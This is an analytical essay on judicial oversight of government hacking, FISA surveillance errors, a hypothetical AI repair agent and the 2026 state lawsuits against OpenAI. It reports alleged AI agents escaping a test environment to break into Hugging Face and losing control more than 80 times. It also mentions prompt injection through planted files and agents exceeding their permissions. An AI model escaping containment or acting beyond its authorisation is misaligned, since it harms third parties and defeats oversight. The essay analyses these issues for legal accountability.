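Operation Masquerade, announced by the Justice Department in April 2026, was closer to ordinary repair work. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of TP-Link routers to send selected internet traffic through its own servers, where it collected passwords. The FBI sent the routers commands that gathered evidence, restored legitimate settings and closed the route the hackers had first used to get in. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre outside the FBI, helped test the commands. Owners could reverse the changes with the router's reset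 button. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports, however, that they did not know of the operation beforehand.

The practice continued in November 2026, when the Justice Department announced the court-authorised removal of Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers (*Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026).

The water agent would go further than Masquerade by patching the software itself. Rule 41(b)(6) allows officers to "search" and to "seize or copy", and a patch does none of these in the ordinary sense. The committee that drafted the rule expected investigators to install software remotely, as the FBI pointed out in the KV botnet case, but as a way to carry out a search or seizure. A court that treated a patch as a seizure would be reading the word well beyond its ordinary meaning.

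### Objections and the government's replies

In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, Edgar (2024), a former White House privacy official who teaches cybersecurity law, thinks warrants are the wrong tool for these takedowns. Edgar points out that the hackers will almost certainly never stand trial, so the real purpose is cybersecurity, not criminal investigation. A single judge hears only from the government and applies probable cause, a test the Supreme Court has called "nontechnical". Edgar accepts that the operations so far seem to have done good without causing harm, but worries that the same reasoning could let the government delete any code it considered criminal, such as encryption software if Congress banned it.

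In *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, Schwarz also questioned the legal basis of the Exchange operation. The American Civil Liberties Union had objected before the rule changed that the proposal did not define "remote access". It also complained that the Justice Department's explanations left out crucial details.

To defend searches of innocent owners' computers, the government relies on *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court allowed searches of property belonging to people not suspected of a crime. In the KV botnet case, the FBI also argued that deleting malware remotely was less intrusive than physically seizing hundreds of routers. In The Cipher Brief's *DOJ's Changes Give Law Enforcement Necessary, Lawful Tools*, a defender of the rule argued that it permits no new search techniques and guarantees that a judge is available to review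 an application. These arguments support the warrants' legality better than they answer Edgar's complaint about technical review, because an available judge may still have no way to test a command.

Late notice is a separate complaint. Under the amendment that U.S. Courts (2015) published, officers must make reasonable efforts to give owners a copy of the warrant and a receipt, but the judge can allow them to wait. The FBI has a strong reason to wait while hackers can still respond, as they did in a later operation against a Chinese botnet, when someone tried to overwhelm the FBI's equipment with internet traffic, according to the Justice Department. The wait can also be short. In the Exchange case, prosecutors asked for up to 30 days but made the warrant public four days after the authorised period began.

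The alternative is to warn owners and let them clean their own computers. Edgar describes a 2011 operation against the Coreflood botnet in which the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected machines, and the providers offered their customers tools to remove the malware. The number of infected American machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, which is a good result for a voluntary method, but hackers could still use the many machines that remained infected.

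The PlugX affidavit does not address who would pay if a command broke something on an owner's computer. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims about officials' discretionary decisions, and the government could argue that choosing how to remove malware was such a decision. An owner would first have to connect the problem to the operation, which is harder when notice is delayed.

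Edgar proposes that Congress pass a specific law for these operations. It would let courts seek independent technical advice beforehand and require the government to audit each operation and report any mistakes to the court. Both measures address claims that now rest on an oath. An audit after the first PlugX warrant would have been particularly useful because the FBI later asked for eight more. Officials may not follow the existing procedures unprompted. Mayer, who reviewed unsealed court filings for a *Yale Law Journal* article on government hacking, found a "spotty compliance record".

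### If an AI agent replaced the fixed command

In the PlugX, KV botnet and Exchange cases, the FBI had settled on its commands before it applied for a warrant. If it instead gave an AI agent access to the infected computers and the instruction to "remove PlugX and repair any damage it has done," the legal basis, the 14-day period and the date for notice would stay the same, but the judge would no longer have a list of steps. After the judge signed, the agent would decide what counted as damage and what to delete.

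The warrant might still be valid. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant need not specify exactly how officers will carry it out, and police searching a house decide which drawer to open first. But police search one house at a time and can explain their choices in court. An AI agent could make the same bad choice on thousands of computers before the first owner complained.

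Testing an agent would also give the judge less evidence. The FBI sent every infected computer the same deletion command, so a successful trial on one type of router was good evidence about other routers of that type. An agent that chose among five actions at each of ten steps could follow almost 10 million different sequences. Many would be harmless variations, but no investigator could swear to having tested them all. In an operation the size of PlugX, an agent that damaged 1 per cent of the computers would damage about 43.

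Using an AI agent would also weaken the limits on which computers the FBI could reach. The deletion command worked only through PlugX, so a computer without PlugX could not receive it. An agent with a password or other general access might follow signs of infection from an office computer to the server that controls the pumps. A human investigator who found the same trail could stop and ask for another warrant, but the agent would stop only if its permissions blocked it or it happened to stop on its own.

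The PlugX warrant also forbade the FBI to copy anything on the computers except the malware. A fixed deletion command can comply with that rule because it works without information about what else is on the machine. An agent has to read files and settings to choose its next step. If its model runs on a private developer's servers, the agent would copy the owner's information to that company in normal operation. Hackers who expected the agent could also leave text in a file that the model might treat as an instruction.

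Notice would have to change as well. The FBI could give every PlugX victim the same notice because it had sent the same command to all their computers. If an agent had altered different settings on each computer, owners could not learn from a general notice what to undo, and the judge could not learn from an inventory of deleted malware what else had happened. Each owner would need a record of the changes to their own computer. With repeated warrants, the judge would also have to ask whether the developer had updated the model since the last application.

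The FBI could avoid most of these problems by using AI before it applies for a warrant. An AI agent could study the malware in a laboratory and write a deletion command, which investigators would test and submit to the judge in its final form. The warrant would then describe the operation as precisely as the PlugX warrant did. This approach suits an infection that is identical on thousands of computers, but the water agent has to adapt to different equipment at each utility. Its warrant would have to rely on limits that someone could check, such as which controllers its account can change.

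## Approving a whole programme and finding out whether it was described correctly

The judge in the PlugX case approved a method for choosing computers without seeing a list of them. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved programmes this way on a far larger scale for about two decades. Congress created the court in 1978 to decide applications for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Its judges work in secret and usually hear only from the government. Several of their opinions are now public and show what happened when the government had described a programme incorrectly.

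The largest programme the court currently oversees comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a "certification" once a year, with written rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. The court either orders corrections or approves the rules for up to a year. No judge approves the individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 of them in 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

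### The telephone records

In May 2006, the court began ordering phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of their call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people who were not under investigation, and Judge Reggie Walton later wrote that this alone would ordinarily justify a refusal. The court had agreed because the government swore that it needed the whole archive to find terrorists and promised strict rules for searching it. Analysts could search only with a number that specific facts connected to a terrorist group, a standard called "reasonable, articulable suspicion".

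The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Walton signed on 2 March, describes how the rules failed. The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers and other identifiers that interested its analysts. Every day a program compared the list with the new records and reported any matches. In August 2006, the NSA told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. In January 2009, the list held 17,835 identifiers, and only 1,935 of them, about 11 per cent, had met it. Each comparison used the records, so the NSA had broken the court's rules daily since the programme began.

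The court learned of the error from the government. The alert list came up at an NSA briefing that Justice Department lawyers attended on 9 January 2009, according to a memorandum by the U.S. government (2009). The court received written notice six days later, as an August report by the U.S. government (2009) confirms. By then the false description had gone uncorrected for more than two years, and the NSA had repeated it in every report submitted with a renewal request.

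An NSA lawyer had drafted the 2006 description and asked colleagues to check that it was accurate, but nobody who knew the system corrected it. The NSA said that some staff had thought the rules covered only "archived" data, not records that had just arrived. Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA itself decided when to archive a record and so could have made the rules optional. The most revealing explanation of why the error lasted so long came from the NSA's director, who told the court in February 2009 that there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

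Other violations did not involve the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access. One analyst failed to install the new version. Two others then used 280 unchecked identifiers even though the new software was fully in place. In February 2009, an internal review found a second automated tool that had been searching the records improperly since May 2006.

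Walton concluded that the rules had "never functioned effectively", but he let the NSA keep collecting records. He barred analysts from searching them unless the court approved a particular identifier or someone faced an imminent threat to life. If analysts searched because of such a threat, the government had to notify the court by 5 p.m. the next business day. NSA engineers could still use the data to repair the system. To regain normal access, the government had to finish its review of the whole system, report every further violation, and swear that it had tested its technical fixes and that they worked.

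That last condition shows that Walton would no longer accept a new safeguard as proof that the NSA had solved a problem. In a separate matter, the NSA had relied on a filter to keep out data it had no right to collect, but the filter had not worked since a collection site opened six months earlier.

The court restored the NSA's power to choose search terms in September 2009. Two months later, Walton found the agency's new reports on its searches insufficiently detailed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan database. He had also questioned the programme's value. In nearly three years it had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government named three preliminary investigations that had started from them. In 2014, a federal privacy board reported that it could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had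 made a concrete difference to the outcome. The government had also described the archive as vital, a claim the judges were even less able to check than the alert list.

### Upstream collection

The second error concerned what the NSA was collecting. Under Section 702, the NSA gets some messages from internet companies and others from the cables that carry internet traffic. Collection from the cables is called upstream collection. The judges had thought an upstream search for a target's email address would collect messages to, from or about that address. On 2 May 2011, the government sent a letter of "clarification". Judge John Bates wrote that October, in an opinion for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, that the government had first disclosed in that letter that the NSA was acquiring entire "transactions", which could include material unrelated to the target.

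A transaction is a bundle of data that travels together. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, the page may contain previews of 20 messages. If one of them mentions the target's address, the NSA's equipment may take all 20, including any messages between two Americans in the United States, which Section 702 does not allow the agency to collect intentionally.

The court had been approving this collection since 2008, almost three years before it learned what the collection involved. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major programme. From May to September, the court questioned the government through written submissions, staff meetings and a hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

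To answer the judge's concerns, NSA analysts read a sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million the agency had acquired over six months. *The 2011 Disclosures*, emptywheel's page-by-page blog notes on the opinion, lists the results. The sample contained 5,081 transactions with more than one message, and ten of these included a wholly domestic message. The court estimated from this that the 13.25 million included between 996 and 4,965 such transactions, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

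The review gave the judge much firmer evidence than the government's earlier descriptions, but it had gaps. Analysts could not establish the location of the people involved in another 224 transactions, more than 20 times the number they confirmed as domestic. If a tenth of those were domestic, the best estimate would rise from about 2,600 to about 8,400. The analysts also stopped examining a transaction once they found that it held a single message. They worked for the agency whose description had been wrong, and the judge had nobody of his own to check their work by rereading a few hundred transactions. *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers* (Savage, 2017) advised specialists to stop quoting the opinion's other, now dated, figures on how much came from each kind of collection.

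Bates accepted the collection of bundles as technically unavoidable, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He objected to the NSA's proposal to keep each bundle afterwards and leave analysts to judge a message's relevance when they came across it. He held that this violated both the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, and gave the government 30 days to correct the rules or stop that part of the collection.

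New rules took effect on 31 October 2011. According to a later opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the NSA had to store the riskiest bundles separately and could release one for general use only after a specially trained analyst had found no wholly domestic message in it. That November, the court ruled that the government had adequately corrected the faults.

The correction failed too. The 2011 rules also barred analysts from searching upstream data for a named American, and in October 2016 the government admitted that analysts had been doing so far more often than it had disclosed. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed an "institutional lack of candor". She held back approval for months, and in 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. Bates had approved the ban in 2011 without any test of whether the NSA's search tools would enforce it.

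### What counts as a search

The FBI can search Section 702 data for a particular American without a warrant, using a name or an email address. Its count of these searches has fallen sharply since 2021. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives 2,964,643 for 2021. The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 119,383 for 2022, 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025.

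Part of the fall followed a software change in 2021. Until then, an agent's ordinary search of FBI databases also covered Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it, so agents, like the NSA's 31 analysts, could break the rules without noticing. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Locke Step that favours a warrant requirement, describes an April 2022 opinion that reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In 2024, Congress required sign-off, a written justification and a record for each search.

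A secret ruling of 17 March 2026 casts doubt on the latest counts. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reporting by Wired and *The New York Times*, the court objected to filters in the agencies' software. An analyst might search for a foreign target, get 5,000 messages, and then filter them for those involving one woman in Chicago. The agencies had not treated this filtering as a search. The court held that it was one and ordered them to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, and no outcome is public.

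Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 per cent. If auditors work from recorded searches, this figure could be accurate and still mislead. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's account, argues that the filters kept some searches out of both the audits and the annual totals. In an invented example, adding 1,000 unrecorded, improper filter searches to 7,413 recorded ones would lower the compliance rate from 98.9 per cent to about 87 per cent. Nobody outside the government can calculate the real effect, because the ruling remains unpublished. Two senators say the legal deadline for its release passed on 13 September, and the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it in November.

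### An approval that outlived its statute

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, after several brief extensions that year. The House had rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Collection continued, because the law that created Section 702 also keeps existing orders in force until they expire. A company that refuses to hand over data risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

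The March 2026 approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. Reform groups oppose that route because lawmakers would get no separate vote on requiring a warrant to search for Americans, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains. The programme therefore depends on a secret order in which the court reportedly criticised how agencies were using the data.

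If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2016, the court received 1,752 applications of all kinds. At that rate, individual applications for the 349,823 targets of 2025 would take about 200 years. In practice, the government would abandon most of the targets, many of whom would not meet the higher probable-cause standard anyway. Support for programme approval and distrust of it both stem from the scale of surveillance it makes possible.

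A legislature should decide in advance what happens to the water agent if the law behind its approval expires. Stopping the agent halfway through a repair could be dangerous, but so could letting it run for nine months under rules that lawmakers had declined to renew.

### Outside advisers to the court

In 2009 and 2011, nobody at the court had the job of challenging the government's account. Congress changed that in 2015 by creating a panel of amici curiae, or "friends of the court", who have security clearance and can argue against the government or explain technology. The court must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and may appoint one for technical help. The 2024 reform extended this requirement to the annual review of Section 702, unless the court finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

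In 2018, amici argued that the FBI was not keeping the legally required records of its searches for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg largely agreed, an appeals court upheld his ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The dispute was about written rules, which an outsider could compare with the statute.

An amicus would have had more trouble with the alert list, because the NSA's written account of it looked lawful. A technical adviser might have asked the NSA to count the identifiers on the list by approval status, which a simple database query could do, but would first have had to suspect that some were unapproved. An amicus also normally works from what the government supplies and on the issues the judge identifies, and has no general right to log in to the agency's systems.

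### Technical knowledge inside the approving body

Since 2018, the Dutch intelligence services have needed approval from a minister and then from a three-member body, the TIB, before they hack a computer or tap a cable. Two of the members are experienced judges, and the third is a technical specialist who also has a vote. If the TIB finds the minister's permission unlawful, the permission lapses. An application to hack had to describe the technical risks, such as the chance of crashing the target computer, so the specialist could question the method as well as the legal argument.

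The services complained that this was too slow and rigid for pursuing state-backed hackers. A hacker may use one rented server for a few days and then move to another that belongs to an innocent company. An application that accurately described the first server would be out of date by the time the services wanted to enter the second. In 2021, an official evaluation of the law recommended that some of the control take place during operations instead of before them.

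A temporary law did this on 1 July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The TIB still decides whether such an operation may begin, but it no longer assesses the technical risks of hacking beforehand, and the services can follow a known target to a new server without a new application. In exchange, the separate supervisory body, the CTIVD, watches operations as they happen and can order the services to stop or to destroy data. Its earlier findings on lawfulness had mostly been advisory. Ministers can also appeal either body's decisions to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

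Bert Hubert, a software developer who was then the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan. He objected that it removed much of the work for which the TIB needed a technical expert. A supervisor who steps in during an operation may also be too late, because the services may already have copied the data or crashed the machine. Defenders of the law answer that a supervisor can examine what the services are doing, whereas the TIB could only examine what the services expected to do.

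The defenders have the better argument on moving targets, because no application can accurately describe a server that the hacker has not yet rented. Their case is weaker on technical risk, because a supervisor can order the services to delete data but cannot undo a crash. A law for the water agent might let it move between similar controllers under continuous supervision, but still require a hearing beforehand on whether a patch could stop a pump.

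In the United Kingdom, technical experts have no vote on surveillance warrants. A minister issues a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles of judicial review. A Technology Advisory Panel advises ministers and the head of the commissioners on new technology and less intrusive techniques. The panel can explain to the commissioners how a kind of system works.

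General education did not protect the commissioners from being given a wrong description. In 2019, MI5, the domestic security service, told them it could not be sure that it was storing and deleting intercepted data as the law required. Sir Adrian Fulford, the head of the commissioners, found that the briefings they had received earlier could not be reconciled with what MI5 had long known. In 2023, a tribunal ruled that there had been serious failings since late 2014 and that the Home Office had not made adequate enquiries when it had reason to, but it declined to quash the warrants. A technical member with a vote might have asked to see the deletion system working, although even the Dutch specialist mainly judged proposed operations, not how data was stored afterwards.

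### Whether the judges are rubber stamps

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court changes many more applications than it refuses. Critics have long called it a rubber stamp because it refuses so few. In 2016, according to the federal courts' administrative office, it granted 1,378 of 1,752 applications as submitted, modified 339, refused 26 in part and refused nine outright. It therefore modified or refused about 21 per cent, including the 0.5 per cent or so that it refused outright. Walton told the Senate in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over three months. Government lawyers also rewrite or withdraw some applications after the court's staff criticise a draft.

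These figures show that judges do not simply approve whatever they receive. They are weak evidence of whether the judges knew what they were approving, because a modification may shorten a warrant or add a reporting duty without correcting a false premise. The court repeatedly renewed the telephone programme while the description of the alert list was wrong. Judges can also approve individual applications that are inaccurate. They approved the wiretapping of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, on applications in which the Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions.

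A better test is who discovers the mistakes. No judge detected any of the following errors by reading the application. Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem with the alert list, an internal NSA review found the second tool, and the government disclosed the upstream transactions. MI5 reported its own failings, years late. The inspector general found the Page errors by comparing the applications with the FBI's files.

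Once the judges knew about the problems, they acted. Walton cut off ordinary access but let collection continue, and Bates threatened to end part of a programme but allowed time for repairs. In 2026 the court approved another year despite its objections. An agency can expect a judge to hesitate before shutting down a programme it has made important to national security, and the operator of a water network could rely on the same reluctance.

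### Signs of a wrong description

A judge who approves a programme approves the system in the application, and the agency may be running a different one. The cases above suggest some warning signs:

- The wording stays the same from one renewal to the next although the system has grown, as with the alert list.
- Lawyers and engineers use an important word differently, such as "archived", "transaction" or "search".
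- The agency can escape a rule by changing where it stores data or what it calls a step.
- Nobody who signs the application can follow one item through the whole system.
- Users can break a rule without realising it.
- The compliance rate covers only the actions that the system records.
- The agency offers a new safeguard without a test of it.

None of these proves that a description is false, but a judge can look for most of them without reading code. In the water case, suppose the agency says that the agent "changes" a pump controller only after an engineer approves. The agent might restart a controller to complete a scan, and the agency might not count a restart as a change. The judge could ask the engineer who maintains the system what counts as a change and how many restarts there were in the past month. If the agency reports no changes and the controllers' own records contain 300 restarts,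 the judge has found the problem before renewing the approval.

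## Asking a court to stop or limit a deployment

Where no law requires prior authorisation, someone who fears harm from a deployment has to ask a court for an injunction. In 2026, ten American states and a group of nonprofits asked courts to limit how companies develop AI models. Most of them wanted to restrict models that nobody had yet deployed, which goes further than challenging a single deployment. Reportedly, no court had granted any of these requests by mid-November.

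### What an applicant must show

The US Supreme Court set the federal courts' test for an interim injunction, which comes before trial, in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). An applicant must show that:

- it will probably win the case
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm if the judge does not act now
- the balance of hardship favours it
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

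Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot make up for later. A water utility's $2 million repair bill would normally not count as irreparable, because a court could order compensation, but residents' illness from unsafe water would.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California because it could injure whales and dolphins. The appeals court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required the harm to be likely. It lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, finding that the need for realistic training outweighed the danger to the animals. A resident who wanted to stop the water agent would also have to show that irreparable harm was likely. An accident at another utility would show that harm was possible, but the resident would need evidence about their own utility's controllers.

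Some judges let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker one on another. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner expressed the idea as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the applicant will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order. Suppose the resident has a 20 per cent chance of winning and stands to suffer harm worth $50 million, while a delay would cost the agency $5 million. The left side is $10 million and the right side is $4 million, so the formula favours an injunction even though the resident will probably lose the case. Under *Winter*, the same resident would fail on the first factor.

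State law can make an injunction easier to get, particularly when the applicant is the state. Consumer-protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices and let attorneys general ask for orders to stop them. The California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) applies when a public body seeks an injunction that legislation expressly allows. If the public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that refusing the injunction would hurt the public more than granting it would hurt the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge compares the actual harms. Florida courts have also excused the state from proving irreparable harm in some consumer cases.

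Most of the 2026 suits also rely on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water. A judge weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct and can order the defendant to end, or "abate", the nuisance. Courts disagree about how far this doctrine covers products. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product.

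### The suits of 2026

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

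On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six things that the judge would forbid:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without written notice of what OpenAI collects, how it uses the data and to whom it discloses them
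- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn that it is unsafe, unreliable and inaccurate
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes that it lacks
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also said AI policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". The pause helps OpenAI argue that no harm is imminent. Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decides when to resume, and courts do not usually treat a dispute as over because the defendant has stopped voluntarily. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

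On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the complaints share long identical passages because the states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The Hindustan Times reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

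OpenAI responded to these suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This response addresses the claims about children but not the request about self-improving models.

The broadest request came on 12 November, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI joined Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and they argue that the companies'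 practices create a public nuisance. One of the nonprofits' law firms, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had brought its own case against OpenAI on 29 September.

California sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during training and testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

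The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. By this count, the injunction would matter far more than the fine, though a court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

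### Whether the order fits the alleged wrong

Judges normally limit an injunction to what is needed to stop the wrong the applicant has proved. If Florida proves that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety, the obvious order would require OpenAI to stop lying and warn users. To halt development of new models, Florida would have to rely on its nuisance or negligence claims, or show that developing the models is itself an unfair practice.

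The October suits have a similar gap. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises their central allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. A judge could accept all of this without deciding anything about models that improve themselves. To close the gap, one of the eight complaints describes the irreparable harm as lost relatives, cyberattacks and a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). Evidence can establish the first two, which have already happened, but the third is a forecast.

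California's request fits best because the alleged wrong is unsafe testing. A court could correct that by ordering OpenAI to test safely, without deciding whether the company may build a more advanced model.

### What the judge would have to find

A judge would also have to find facts before granting each order, and again when deciding whether the company had obeyed it.

| Order sought | Fact the judge would need | Whether anyone can measure it |
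|---|---|---|
| Keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT | Whether they can open and use accounts | Yes, by trying to open test accounts |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety | What OpenAI claims and whether it is true | Yes, if the claim is specific |
| Build no models without independent approval | Whether a body without ties to OpenAI approved the model | Mostly, though a poor review can also end in approval |
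| Make OpenAI's testing safe | Whether agents can leave the test environment unnoticed | Partly, by inspecting it and trying to break out |
| Stop developing the most advanced models | Whether a new model is more advanced than existing ones | Only after someone chooses the tests |
| Build no self-improving models unless aligned | Whether the model improves itself and has human values | There is no accepted measure |

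Oregon's separate suit against OpenAI shows how specific a safety claim can be. On 17 November, the state asked for at least $2 billion and cited tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Testers sent the version of ChatGPT for teenagers more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25 per cent of cases, it offered no hotline, professional or medical resource. If those prompts were a random sample of such messages, the true failure rate would probably lie between 19 and 31 per cent. OpenAI could repeat the test, dispute the choice of prompts or show that a later version does better, and a judge can decide such a dispute with ordinary evidence.

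Florida's first request is difficult to apply because its wording is broad and imprecise. "Any" AI model would include a small spam filter, and "developing" could begin with an engineer's first experiment or with the main training run. A judge would also have to decide whether an approving body that OpenAI pays is independent. Still, these questions concern contracts, dates and documents, which courts routinely handle.

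### "More capable than the current model"

An order against further development needs a way to distinguish a new, more advanced model from an updated old one. Suppose it forbids any model "more capable than the current model". The current model scores 75 on a coding test and 65 on a chemistry test, and the new one scores 80 and 60. Both average 70. If coding counts for 60 per cent, the new model scores higher, at 72 to 71. If chemistry counts for 60 per cent, it scores lower, at 68 to 69. The test scores alone therefore can't determine which model is more capable, because the ranking also depends on a choice about how much each skill matters.

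A judge could forbid a higher score on any of the tests, which would avoid having to decide how much each one counts. But that order would also block an update that made the model better at refusing dangerous requests if the updated model answered one more chemistry question correctly. The judge could instead choose only tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. Those tests would match the alleged harm more closely, but the same model can score higher when an engineer gives it better tools or more time.

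"Current" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the model customers use or the best model inside the company. California alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are drastically more advanced than those on sale, so under the first reading OpenAI might already have been in violation when the judge signed the order. Under the second, outsiders may not know how capable the current model is.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer can test a model only once it exists, at least in part, whereas an order against developing it has to apply from the start. The computing power and money that a developer plans to spend on training are easier to check in advance, but they are poor measures of capability because better training methods can produce a stronger model with less computing power.

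### "Aligned with human values"

AI researchers usually call a model aligned when it reliably acts as its developers or users intend. Alignment with human values also requires those intentions to be good. Suppose the water agent can stop an attack on the chlorine controls only by cutting off water to 5,000 homes for two hours. Some residents would want it to do so at once, while others would want a person to decide, particularly if a dialysis patient lived in one of the homes. An expert could testify about what the agent did in 500 tests of this situation, but not about which choice human values require.

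A judge could replace the phrase with specific rules, such as "never cut off water without an engineer's approval". Experts can test whether a system obeys such rules, but the order would then cover only those rules, and the states fear a system that behaves well in tests and badly later. The word "ensure" makes the condition even stricter because it requires a guarantee about future conduct.

The condition also applies only to "self-improving" models. California describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building the next generation of models. If engineers use a model to write some of its successor's training code and check every line themselves, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model is improving itself. A judge would need a threshold, such as whether the model starts training runs without a person's approval.

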